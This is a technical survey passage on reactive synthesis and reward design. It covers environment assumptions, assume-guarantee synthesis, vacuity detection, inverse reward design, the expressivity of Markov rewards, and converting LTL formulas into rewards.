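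In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in supervisors for robots, including a quadcopter, whose actions can fail and need retrying. They note that under the strict reading, a controller can still escape a liveness guarantee by preventing a liveness assumption from holding. One version of their retry conditions, which also kept a memory of unfinished actions, was realizable but could produce strategies that trapped the robot in cycles where it could never reach its goal.

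### Leaving the environment a way to comply

One remedy is to write only assumptions that the system can't make false. Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, calls an assumption *ensurable* if the environment can always satisfy it whatever the controller does, starting from any history that hasn't already ruled it out. For properties that LTL can express, he proves that these are exactly the assumptions that no controller strategy can rule out. Any satisfiable assumption about inputs alone is ensurable, including G F a. The pair of assumptions in the request example is not ensurable, because it ties future requests to grants that may never come.

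The arbiter's alternative assumption, that access is never off while a process holds a grant, shows a gap in this test. The assumption is ensurable because an environment can satisfy it by leaving access on forever. But a real access signal does go off, and a single grant while it is off makes the assumption false. Under the plain implication, the arbiter then satisfies the specification whatever it does next. The strict reading closes this particular gap, because the same grant violates the lock at a moment when the environment has not violated anything.

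Allowing only ensurable assumptions also excludes some that engineers often need to describe how an environment reacts. One example is the assumption that a client waits for its grant and then always comes back with another request. This may be true of the client, but it is not ensurable, because a controller can defeat it by never granting a request.

Another remedy restricts the system. Bloem and colleagues describe earlier work that defines an *assumption-preserving* system as one that never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumptions. A weaker version, the *best-effort system*, may do so only where every system that achieves the guarantees would have had to. To ensure the stronger property, one can check in advance that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does, which is a synthesis problem with the roles of system and environment swapped. Bloem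 and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. The maze does not meet it because a robot can block the obstacle, even though a well-behaved robot would not need to.

Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm looks for a strategy that wins in the usual sense and is also *non-conflicting*, meaning that at every point in play the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. For the maze, it returns the sensible strategy.

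This requirement can't go into the specification as another formula. Suppose that in one run of the maze the obstacle never visits its corner. The trace alone doesn't show whether the robot was in the way or the obstacle just never went. That depends on the moves the obstacle could have made but didn't. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, so no LTL formula can express "leave the other side a way to succeed". Majumdar and colleagues therefore had to build this part of the intent into the synthesis algorithm.

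Their algorithm has the same worst-case growth rate as the standard symbolic one, although it ran about ten times slower on the original mazes. It also depends on the environment being able to take any opening the robot leaves. In their example, the obstacle might need to return to the lower left to recharge its battery before it can reach the upper right. If the robot's strategy leaves only the upper right open when the obstacle needs to recharge, the obstacle is stuck, even though it formally still has a way through.

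### Two components that depend on each other

Often the environment is another program that someone also has to write. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Concurrent Reactive Programs with Partial Information* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) uses Peterson's protocol, in which two processes share a critical section, a piece of code that only one may run at a time. Each process must eventually enter it after raising its flag.

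If a tool designs two processes to cooperate fully, each can come to rely on accidental details of the other's design. One such tool found a solution in which process 2 sets the shared variable "turn" to false and then waits until process 1 sets it to true. This works as long as process 1 keeps returning to the critical section. If someone later gives process 1 a long job of its own, process 2 waits forever. Treating the processes as adversaries doesn't work either, because then the specification is unrealizable.

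Assume-guarantee synthesis lies between these two. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the specifications of the two processes, it looks for a pair of programs that meets three conditions:

- Process 1, run with any version of process 2, satisfies φ₂ → φ₁.
- Process 2, run with any version of process 1, satisfies φ₁ → φ₂.
- The two synthesized programs together satisfy φ₁ ∧ φ₂.

The last condition rules out solutions in which both processes fail, which would otherwise satisfy both implications. The first two conditions let an engineer replace either process with any program that still meets its own specification. In the solution for Peterson's protocol, process 2 waits only while it is process 1's turn and process 1's flag is up, so it can enter the critical section while process 1 is doing other work.

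In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, Chatterjee and Raman (2010) apply the method to two parties who don't trust each other. Each wants the other's signature on a contract, and whoever signs first may get nothing back, so the protocol also includes a trusted third party. Synthesis failed both when it assumed the participants would cooperate fully and when it assumed they were pure enemies. Assume-guarantee synthesis produced protocols in which no group of participants can achieve its own objective at the expense of another's. Its solutions included one published protocol and excluded another with known vulnerabilities. But this definition of an attack covers only attackers who achieve their own objectives, not someone willing to lose the contract in order to hurt the other party.

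Some specifications have a solution when the processes act as partners but none under assume-guarantee synthesis. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give an example in which process 1 must raise a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row. Process 2 must repeat that signal one step later and must never stay low for two steps in a row. Both processes meet their specifications if process 1 raises its signal every second step. If process 1 switches to every third step, it still meets its own specification, but process 2 can no longer do so.

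The method is also harder to apply when processes have private variables. Unless the specification hides these variables, a synthesized process may depend on ones it could never read in a real program. Hiding them makes the general problem undecidable, even for simple safety properties. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by limiting each process's memory. *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021) points out that most assume-guarantee algorithms either rely on the user for the assumptions or need a joint set of strategies before synthesis begins.

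### When an assumption breaks by accident

Even a fully cooperative system can face an environment that breaks the assumptions. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues mention physical surroundings, human operators, bugs in hand-written components, and stray bit errors in hardware as possible sources. In their main example, a flight control system must serve every plane on time, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If 101 arrive, a synthesized system may stop serving planes altogether. It would be far better to turn away the 101st plane or respond a little more slowly, and some groups of 101 planes need no reduction in service.

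The strict reading of GR(1) doesn't help here. After the environment violates a safety assumption once, H ρᵉ is false at every later step and G ρᵉ is false for the whole run. The system then has no remaining obligations, however brief the violation was.

A synthesis tool may use this freedom to make a circuit smaller. Suppose an arbiter must grant each of two requests immediately but may never grant both at once, and its specification assumes that the two requests never come together. If they do, the specification allows the arbiter to ignore every later request. A circuit that ignores them can be smaller than one that recovers.

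Resilient synthesis extends the guarantees to runs with a limited number of violations of the assumptions. *DCSYNTH* (2017) calls a system k,b-resilient if it keeps its guarantees as long as there have been at most k violations since the last recovery period. A recovery period is a stretch of at least b steps in which the assumptions hold throughout. With k = 2 and b = 10, the flight control system keeps its guarantees through two overcrowded steps, and through two more after ten normal steps in a row. A third overcrowded step before it recovers can still shut down the airport.

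The engineer has to choose k in advance or rerun the computation for several values. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) avoids this by computing the most resilient controller directly. But some violations break the guarantees whatever the controller does. When both requests reach the small arbiter together, the guarantees require it to grant both and also forbid it to, so no design can keep them through even one such step.

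Robust synthesis therefore allows the system to violate its guarantees, but limits how much. Georgescu and colleagues describe a version in which violating a formula carries a penalty, and the system's total penalty must be less than k times the environment's. Suppose the two requests arrive together at three steps. If the arbiter serves one of them each time and then continues normally, it breaks its guarantees only at those three steps. If it instead stops responding after the first of these steps, it breaks them again at every later request, so its errors eventually exceed any fixed multiple of three.

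Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues point out that counting errors works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, because nobody can observe the moment when "eventually" fails. The existing methods also optimize only for the worst case, so the system may still do less than it could in an easier environment. The engineer also has to decide how bad each error is, for example whether turning away one plane is worse than delaying ten others, and by how much. This is the problem of choosing reward weights again, and Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single number can express how desirable a system is.

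One can also change the specification after an assumption is violated. Georgescu and colleagues record the inputs that broke the assumption, weaken it until it allows them, and synthesize again, relaxing guarantees only if they have to. In all five of their case studies, which include a lift and a mine pump, the new specification kept every original guarantee. A simpler method, which deletes violated assumptions and unachievable guarantees, lost some guarantees in three of the five. But the search for a new specification is slow. It covered more than 4,500 specifications for the mine pump, and they recommend it only where there is no hard time limit. An airport with 101 planes overhead would need another method to handle them while the search runs.

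### Rewards outside the environment their designer had in mind

A reward function has no left-hand side, so there are no assumptions whose violation would release the agent from its objective. If an air-traffic agent earns a point for each plane it lands safely, the 101st plane is worth a point too. The agent also can't satisfy its objective by breaking an assumption. In the maze, a robot that earns a point for each visit to its own corners gains nothing by sitting in the obstacle's. In this sense a reward function meets the aim "don't be lazy" automatically. Although the objective still applies with 101 planes, a learned policy may do badly if it trained only on smaller numbers.

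A reward function may no longer express what its designer intended when the environment differs from the one she expected. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt, grass and the target, and her reward function works well on maps made of these. But it includes no penalty for lava, so if the robot encounters lava on the shortest route, it drives in.

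Alice assumed that the robot would meet only the terrain she had in mind, but this assumption appears nowhere in her reward function. Adjusting a reward by trial and error "only guarantees good behavior in the training environment" (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018, *Active Inverse Reward Design*).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and take into account the maps for which she wrote it. They model a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as how many cells of each terrain a route crosses. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour on the training maps:

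P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × V)

The written weights produce some behaviour on the training maps. V is the value of that behaviour under the true weights, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. If two sets differ only in their weight for lava, V is the same for both, because no route on the training maps touches lava. Alice's reward is therefore not evidence for one over the other, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before seeing her reward.

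The robot then plans cautiously by sampling possible true weights and preferring routes that do well under the worst of them. Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

In the experiment, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5% of each test map. A robot that optimized the written reward as given often drove onto the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors agreed on every training map but one of them gave similar readings for lava and the target. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

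Harder versions described each cell with 50 raw measurements and had no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the reward was a direct function of these measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

The robot avoids anything new, even a pot of gold, if it never appeared on the training maps, because its weight is equally uncertain. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to simple environments. Mindermann and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by asking the designer to choose between candidate rewards, and their version did substantially better in test environments.

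Writing a formula instead of a reward function would not have solved Alice's problem. F target ∧ G ¬grass also omits lava, so a robot can cross lava and still satisfy the formula if it survives to reach the target.

### What a written assumption is worth

Suppose Alice had also written the assumption G(dirt ∨ grass ∨ target), which means the robot is always on dirt, grass or the target. A colleague could read it and ask about lava before anyone deployed the robot. A program could also check it while the robot runs. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models to repair robot controllers, defines a violation of a safety assumption by the inputs and outputs at one step and the inputs at the next, so a monitor that remembers a single step can detect it.

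Georgescu and colleagues respond to the monitor's alarm by repairing the specification. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a method that calls a human operator instead. The controller compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy and alerts the operator a set number of steps before a failure becomes possible. It sends no alert as long as the environment isn't acting like an adversary.

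A log can reveal a failed assumption only if it is a safety assumption. The arbiter's original assumption, G a (access is always on), fails visibly the first time access goes off. Its replacement, G F a (access always comes back), is far more realistic, but no log can show that it has failed, because access that has been off for a week may still come back tomorrow. An engineer who wants an alarm has to write a deadline, such as "access returns within 100 steps". That assumption is stronger, so the environment is more likely to break it.

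A monitor can also check an assumption only against what the sensors and classifiers report. In the hardest version of the lava experiment, the classifier gives every cell one of the three familiar labels. Alice's assumption would then be true at every step, even on lava, and the monitor would report no violation. Writing the assumption down helps only if the robot can detect that a cell fits none of the three labels.

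An engineer also does not have to put a written assumption on the left of an implication. Alice could keep her reward function, list the assumption beside it, and have the monitor stop the robot when the assumption fails. The robot would then gain nothing by breaking the assumption, as long as she makes sure that stopping early does not raise its total reward. If every step subtracts a point, a robot far from the target could get a higher total by driving onto the lava so that the monitor stops it.

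## Can a specification be satisfied without doing what was wanted?

The robot that parks in the obstacle's corner satisfies its specification by making an assumption false. A system can also satisfy its specification without doing what was wanted when every assumption holds, or when the specification makes no assumptions. Hardware engineers encountered this problem in the 1990s, when they began automatically checking chip designs against temporal formulas. A common requirement was G(request → F grant), which means "every request is eventually granted". If a bug keeps the request signal low forever, this formula is true on every trace and the design passes. The engineer may conclude that the granting logic works, even though no run has used it.

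### Parts of a formula that do no work

Engineers call a pass of this kind vacuous. Under the usual definition, from Beer and colleagues at IBM, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced by any other formula and the system would still pass (as stated in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*).

Nobody can try every replacement, but often one is enough. In G(request → F grant), the part F grant can only help the formula by being true, so the hardest replacement is "false". A system that passes with "false" in that place would pass with anything there. The request stands on the left of the implication, where being true makes the formula harder to satisfy, so its hardest replacement is "true". These two tests catch different systems:

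| Replacement | Resulting formula | Systems that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| "false" for F grant | G ¬request | Those in which no request ever comes |
| "true" for request | G F grant | Those that keep granting forever, whether or not anyone asks |

The engineer checks the system again with each stronger formula, and a pass means that the replaced part did not affect whether the system satisfied the original formula. If a part appears more than once, the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy may be a signal that changes from step to step, which requires a more elaborate test.

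Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, check whether every part of a formula affects whether the system satisfies it. Their method also generates an "interesting witness", which in this example is a run that satisfies the formula and contains a request, so the engineer can see the requirement in action. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply the idea to recorded test runs, picking out those that satisfy a requirement without ever triggering it.

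The IBM researchers reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. "Always" seems too strong, because *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the engineers did not consider every vacuity a problem.

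### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

These tests need a system to run on, but Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, look for vacuity in the formula alone. They call a formula inherently vacuous if one of its parts can be replaced with an arbitrary signal without changing the formula's meaning. For example, G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant) means the same as G F grant, because the system is always either busy or not busy. If two engineers each wrote one of the clauses, they might not notice that being busy makes no difference.

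Fisman and colleagues prove that if a formula is vacuous in every system, the same part of it is idle in all of them. Otherwise, each part would matter in some system that satisfies the formula, and one could combine these systems into a single system that can start out as any of them. The combined system would still satisfy the formula, and every part would matter in it, so the formula would not be vacuous there.

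To test a part ψ of a formula φ, one replaces ψ with a fresh signal x and checks whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x], where φ[ψ ← x] is φ after the replacement. If no trace does, φ implies φ[ψ ← x] for every x, so ψ is idle. In the worst case, this test is about as hard as checking that φ is satisfiable. In synthesis, two formulas count as equivalent if the same systems realize both, and the test is then about as hard as checking realizability.

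Redundancy is common in real specifications. Fisman and colleagues cite an experiment on an actual hardware block in which 9 of 17 formulas were redundant. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) shows that vacuities are also common in benchmark specifications, and that removing them can make synthesis significantly faster. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) shows how to detect redundant requirements in programs with integer variables. In one example, a program must at every step either add 1 to x or set x to 10,000. A further requirement, that x reach at least 10,000 infinitely often, is redundant, but a tool has to reason about arithmetic to detect this.

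Deleting a redundant requirement doesn't change which systems are acceptable. But the redundancy may mean that the engineer intended a stronger requirement and wrote it down wrongly.

### When a tool chooses the behaviour

In verification, somebody has designed the system to do a job, and a vacuous pass is usually an accident. A synthesis tool works only from the formula and may return any system that satisfies it. Take the arbiter from earlier without its access signal. It must answer both processes but never grant both at once:

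G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂) ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

The environment controls the requests, so the arbiter can't satisfy this specification by preventing them, but it can satisfy it by ignoring them. Kress-Gazit and Torfah show an arbiter that does this by granting process 1 and process 2 in turn forever. It satisfies both G F g₁ and G F g₂, so the specification holds whatever the values of r₁ and r₂. The arbiter needs only two states, so a tool that looks for small systems is likely to produce it.

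Coverage analysis, another check that Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe, would not catch this. It flips one output in one state and tests whether the system still satisfies the specification. In the alternating arbiter, every flip causes a violation, because turning g₁ off leaves process 1 waiting forever and turning it on in the other state clashes with g₂. The specification therefore appears to determine every output, even though nobody wanted this arbiter.

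An engineer can instead ask for a system that satisfies the specification non-vacuously. Every trace must still satisfy the formula, but for each signal in it, at least one trace must also violate the stronger formula produced by replacing that signal. Replacing r₁ with "true" gives G F g₁, so on at least one trace the grants to process 1 must eventually stop. LTL can't require that such a trace exist, just as it couldn't express the requirement to leave the obstacle a way through the maze.

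An extension of the synthesis tool PARTY handles this by fixing the number of states in advance and having a constraint solver fill in the transitions and outputs. Some constraints require every trace to satisfy the specification. Others require the solver to find, for each stronger formula, a path that ends in a loop and violates the formula. If the solver finds no solution, the user can allow more states.

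The first non-vacuous mutual-exclusion arbiter is only a modest improvement. Grants to process 1 stop on some traces and grants to process 2 stop on others, which is all the definition requires. But if neither process ever makes a request, the arbiter still keeps granting process 2. The tool can then search for a *less vacuous* system, which must produce a witness for every input sequence that produced one in the previous system and for at least one more. With four states, the tool finds an arbiter whose grants to a process eventually stop once that process stops making requests.

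The developers tested the method by deleting requirements from three complete arbiter specifications and running the tool on what remained. All three resulting arbiters still satisfied the deleted requirements. That is encouraging, but the examples were small and all of the same kind of system, and nothing guarantees the result in general.

A less vacuous system isn't always closer to the intent, either. Suppose an arbiter has to satisfy G r → F g, which means that if a request stays on forever, a grant comes eventually. An arbiter that waits 10 steps before granting avoids a grant whenever the process withdraws its request in that time. One that waits 11 steps avoids a few more grants, so it is less vacuous. There is no least vacuous system, because an arbiter can always wait one more step, and each added step makes the process wait longer for its grant.

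### Requirements that nobody wrote

The alternating arbiter shows both vacuity and underspecification, but the two can occur separately. The robot that reaches the target without its boxes satisfies F target ∧ G ¬obstacle non-vacuously, because replacing either part with "false" gives a formula it violates. No vacuity test can detect the missing boxes, because the formula doesn't mention them. Likewise, when a language model writes code to satisfy a weak formal contract, no vacuity test can detect what the contract omits. In a milder case, Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that responds properly to requests but always serves process 1 first when both processes send requests at once. The tool set this order because the engineer hadn't specified one.

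A vacuous system can also be what the engineer wanted. If the two processes are supposed to have fixed time slots, the alternating arbiter is a good design, and a better specification would be G F g₁ ∧ G F g₂ ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂). A vacuity test shows that the requests play no role, but the engineer has to decide whether they should.

### Repairing the arbiter

If they should, the specification needs a clause against unrequested grants. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the implication with an equivalence:

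G(r₁ ↔ F g₁)

The formula doesn't correctly specify "grant if and only if requested", though it reads that way. It applies separately at every step, and F g₁ covers the whole future, so the formula fails when process 1 makes no request at step 0 but makes one at step 1.

1. At step 0, r₁ is false, so F g₁ must be false. Process 1 can then never receive a grant, at step 0 or later.
2. At step 1, r₁ is true, so F g₁ must be true. Process 1 must receive a grant at step 1 or later.

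No sequence of grants satisfies both, and the environment can always send these inputs, so the specification is unrealizable. In effect, the equivalence restricts the process instead of the arbiter, because once r₁ turns off, it has to stay off forever. At least the synthesis tool would report the problem.

Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, give a repair that does work. For each process i, they keep the original promise and add two clauses:

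- ¬gᵢ W rᵢ: no grant comes before the first request.
- G(gᵢ → X(¬gᵢ W rᵢ)): after a grant, no further grant comes until there is a new request.

If process 1 first requests access at step 1, the arbiter withholds g₁ at step 0 and may grant it from step 1 on. If both processes request access at the same time, the arbiter can serve one and then the other. The alternating arbiter violates the first clause as soon as it grants access to a process that hasn't requested it. A request that arrives in the same step as a grant counts as answered by that grant, which may still surprise an engineer.

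Bloem and colleagues don't recommend relying on such clauses. People easily forget them and often get them wrong, producing unrealizable specifications, as the equivalence shows. The clauses also restrict the system more than necessary and make the specification harder to read. Even the repaired version lets the arbiter take a million steps to make each grant. A fixed deadline would prevent this, but the right deadline depends on how many processes there are and how long a step lasts.

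Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues similarly argue that a specification should ideally describe what the system should do and leave out how. An engineer who has to spell out the correct behaviour in every situation might as well write the system by hand.

### Scores for choosing among correct systems

The engineer wants as few unnecessary grants as possible, which is a matter of degree. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore keep the logical requirement and add a score that ranks the systems satisfying it. Each step of a run earns points, and the run's score is the long-run average of points per step, called the mean payoff. A system's score is the one it gets under the worst possible inputs. A system that violates the logical requirement ranks below every system that satisfies it, however many points it earns.

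One paper compares three arbiters for a single process. All three satisfy G(r → g ∨ X g), which means each request gets a grant in the same step or the next.

| Arbiter | 1 point per step without a grant | 1 point per step without an unnecessary grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Grants as soon as asked | 0 | 1 |
| Waits one step when it can | 1/2 | 1 |

Both scoring rules are meant to discourage unnecessary grants, but the rule that counts all grants scores an arbiter that grants only when asked no better than one that grants at every step regardless of requests. The worst input for that rule is a request at every step, and on that input both arbiters grant every time.

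The problem is worse if the requirement is only that grants come eventually, G(r → F g). An arbiter that grants once every k steps, whether or not anyone has asked, satisfies this and scores 1 − 1/k under the rule that counts all grants. It scores 0.999 if it grants every 1,000 steps and 0.9999 if it grants every 10,000. The requirement prevents grants from stopping altogether, but the score keeps rising as they become rarer, so no such arbiter has the highest score. Near-optimal arbiters can also be vacuous, since these ignore the requests. Bloem and colleagues recommend penalizing only unnecessary grants in this case.

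An engineer will usually want fast grants too, and must then decide how to combine two scores. One can add them or order them lexicographically, so that the second score only breaks ties in the first. Suppose the scores measure how quickly an arbiter serves two processes, and one run scores (1, 1/2) while another scores (1/2, 1). The sums are equal, but if process 1 has priority, the lexicographic order ranks the first run higher.

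Bloem and colleagues show how to turn a lexicographic order, which has no explicit weights, into an ordinary weighted sum, m × r₁ + r₂, where r₁ is the higher-priority reward and r₂ the lower-priority one. When the logical requirement is a safety property, each side can play optimally without memory, so the result depends on the average reward around loops in the game. If the rewards are whole numbers and the game has N states, two different loop averages for r₁ differ by at least 1/N². Setting m to N² × R + 1, where R is the largest possible value of r₂, therefore makes the smallest gain in r₁ outweigh any loss in r₂. With 100 states and R = 10, m is 100,001.

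The collision penalty in the warehouse posed the same problem, because it had to exceed the number of steps a collision could save. A synthesis tool can calculate a sufficient weight because it is given the whole game, but a designer writing rewards for an unfamiliar building doesn't have that information.

Adding scores is a large concession to reward functions. "Correct" leaves out much of what an engineer cares about, and numbers are often the more natural way to express the rest. A badly chosen score produces bad behaviour, just as a badly chosen reward does, but it can't make the system break the logical requirement. How much this helps depends on the requirement. "Within two steps" keeps the arbiter useful under either scoring rule, but "eventually" allows it to become almost useless.

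### The same failures in reward functions

The extreme case of a vacuous specification is a tautology, which every system satisfies. People who know the notation do write them by mistake. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, participants had to formalize the requirement that a vehicle's speed v rises above 100 within the first 30 seconds and then remains above 100 for another 20. One participant with a background in formal logic wrote, in effect:

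F≤30 (v > 100 → G≤20 (v > 100))

Here F≤30 means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds" and G≤20 means "throughout the next 20 seconds". If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its left side is false. Otherwise, the speed stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the implication is true at the start. Even a parked car therefore satisfies the formula. Replacing → with ∧ fixes this.

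A reward function that gives every policy the same total is the counterpart of a tautology. If a test drive always lasts 60 seconds and the car earns a point per second, every policy scores 60 and is therefore optimal. A program can recognize a tautology from the formula alone, by checking that no trace satisfies its negation, but whether a reward's total is constant can depend on the environment. If the drive ends early when the car crashes, the same point per second rewards avoiding crashes, and parking becomes one of the best policies.

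Doing nothing is also the best response to an objective made up only of prohibitions. A warehouse robot that loses a point per collision and can't earn any scores highest by standing still, provided that nothing runs into it. The formula G ¬obstacle, without F target, has the same flaw. Whether a vacuity test detects it can depend on how the engineer phrases the prohibition. Replacing ¬obstacle with "false" in G ¬obstacle gives a formula that no robot satisfies, so the stationary robot passes non-vacuously and the test misses the flaw. If the engineer had written G(moving → ¬obstacle), the same replacement would give G ¬moving, which the stationary robot satisfies, so the test would report a problem.

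An engineer can run a rough version of the vacuity test on a reward function by deleting a term and checking whether the best policy changes. In the earlier warehouse example, the clean route scored 4 and the short route with a collision scored 6. Without the collision penalty, they would score 4 and 7. The robot takes the short route either way, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice, and the test would reveal this before the robot hit a shelf. The test requires solving the planning problem again for each term, and the result holds only for the floor plan tested. On a floor where the clean route is only half a step longer, or where the two routes are the same length, the same one-point penalty would change the robot's choice.

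## Can a temporal-logic goal be turned into a reward function without loss?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms accept only rewards, so an engineer who wants an agent to learn from a formula usually has to convert it into a reward. Some objectives can be expressed in only one of the two forms. The mismatch is greatest for Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state and action.

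### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function makes exactly those policies optimal. One such set is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which allows a robot to go north forever or east forever but not to mix the two.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and lights a red or a green lamp in each, and the designer wants different colours in the two rooms. A policy's return is the value of its choice in one room plus the value of its choice in the other. The two acceptable policies (red–green and green–red) together use each of the four room-and-colour choices once, and so do the two unacceptable ones (red–red and green–green), so both pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies earn the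 maximum return, both unacceptable ones must earn it too.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It resembles a realizability check and also needs a complete description of the environment. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward function. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which building the robot will work in may have no correct reward function to write.

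A designer who wants one particular policy, with a fixed action in every state, can always get it by paying 1 for that action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this too easy a test. Agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so a reward function also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Under this stricter test, Markov rewards fail for most objectives of three kinds:

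- Combining several rewards in any way other than a weighted sum, such as maximizing whichever of them is lowest.
- Avoiding risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward doesn't track.
- Keeping options open, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer can write a reward for this in one known environment, by working out from which states the robot can return, but no single reward function works in all environments.

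Lexicographic orders, in which a lower-priority reward only breaks ties, also fail this test. A synthesis tool can replace such an order with a weighted sum, as described earlier, because that sum only has to pick out the best strategy in a known game. But if the sum has to rank every policy, including randomized ones, no finite weight on the higher-priority reward is always large enough, because two policies can differ in that reward by an arbitrarily small amount.

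### Counting visits to a bad state

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give an example with an ordinary objective, maximizing the chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. The agent can choose a bumpy route or an icy one. The bumpy route passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The icy route usually leads safely to the goal, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The bumpy route never succeeds and the icy route succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the icy route is better for any p below 1.

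If the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, subtracts r for each step in a bad state, and sets the discount factor γ to 0.8, then any penalty above 0.16 makes the icy route better when p is 0.1, but no penalty does when p is 0.3. Staying in a bad state forever counts as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 discounted visits, so at p = 0.3 the icy route carries an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 discounted visits, compared with 1 on the bumpy route. Raising the penalty therefore puts the icy route further behind. This happens because the reward function can only subtract a penalty for each visit, while the designer cares whether there are any visits at all.

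In the example, every bad state carries the same penalty. A designer with a map could penalize only the bad state on the bumpy route, but that reward function would be wrong for the next map. A better solution is to give the reward function one bit of memory and reward reaching the goal only if the agent hasn't yet met a bad state. The bumpy route then gets no reward, and the icy route has a positive expected reward for every p below 1. The formula ¬bad U goal already includes this bit of memory, and it means the same thing on every map.

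### What a formula leaves out

As in the warehouse, a plain formula can't express "the sooner the better" or a trade-off between damage and time. An engineer could write one formula for each possible arrival time and give each a weight, but that weighted list would effectively be a reward function.

| Objective | Markov reward | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always move in the same direction | No | Yes, if the trace records the moves |
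| Maximize the chance of never meeting a bad state on the way to the goal | Not with one penalty for all bad states | Yes |
| The sooner the better | Yes | No |
| Accept one scuffed shelf to save ten minutes | Yes | No |
| Always be able to return to the start | One map at a time | One map at a time |

The last row is the same for both because LTL formulas can only describe what happens, not what could happen, as Skalse and Abate note and the maze robot example showed.

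### From formula to reward

A program that converts a formula into a reward adds the memory that a Markov reward lacks. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) illustrates this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, written ¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol). The car can stay at home or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive home.

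1. The program turns the formula into an automaton. This one has three states, "not yet", "once" and "too often", and it accepts a trace if it ends up in "once" and stays there.
2. The program combines the automaton with the environment. Each state of the combined MDP, called the product, is a pair such as (home, once), and every move updates both halves.
3. The program attaches a reward to the accepting states, in this case 1 for each step in "once".

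The automaton now serves as a reward machine, and an ordinary learning algorithm can run on the pairs without access to the formula they came from.

The paper proves that a Markov reward can't express the same goal. Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless run. One car visits the station once and then stays at home, while another never leaves home. A single trip doesn't change an endless average, so both cars average the reward for staying at home. Any reward function that makes the successful policy optimal therefore also makes the failing one optimal.

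### Why rewarding acceptance can go wrong

An automaton generally accepts an infinite trace if transitions marked as accepting occur infinitely often, however far apart they are. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. The second has a 0.5 probability of taking accepting transitions at every step forever, and otherwise never takes one. The first policy satisfies the formula with certainty. But if each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first policy averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5, so an agent that maximizes average reward chooses the second.

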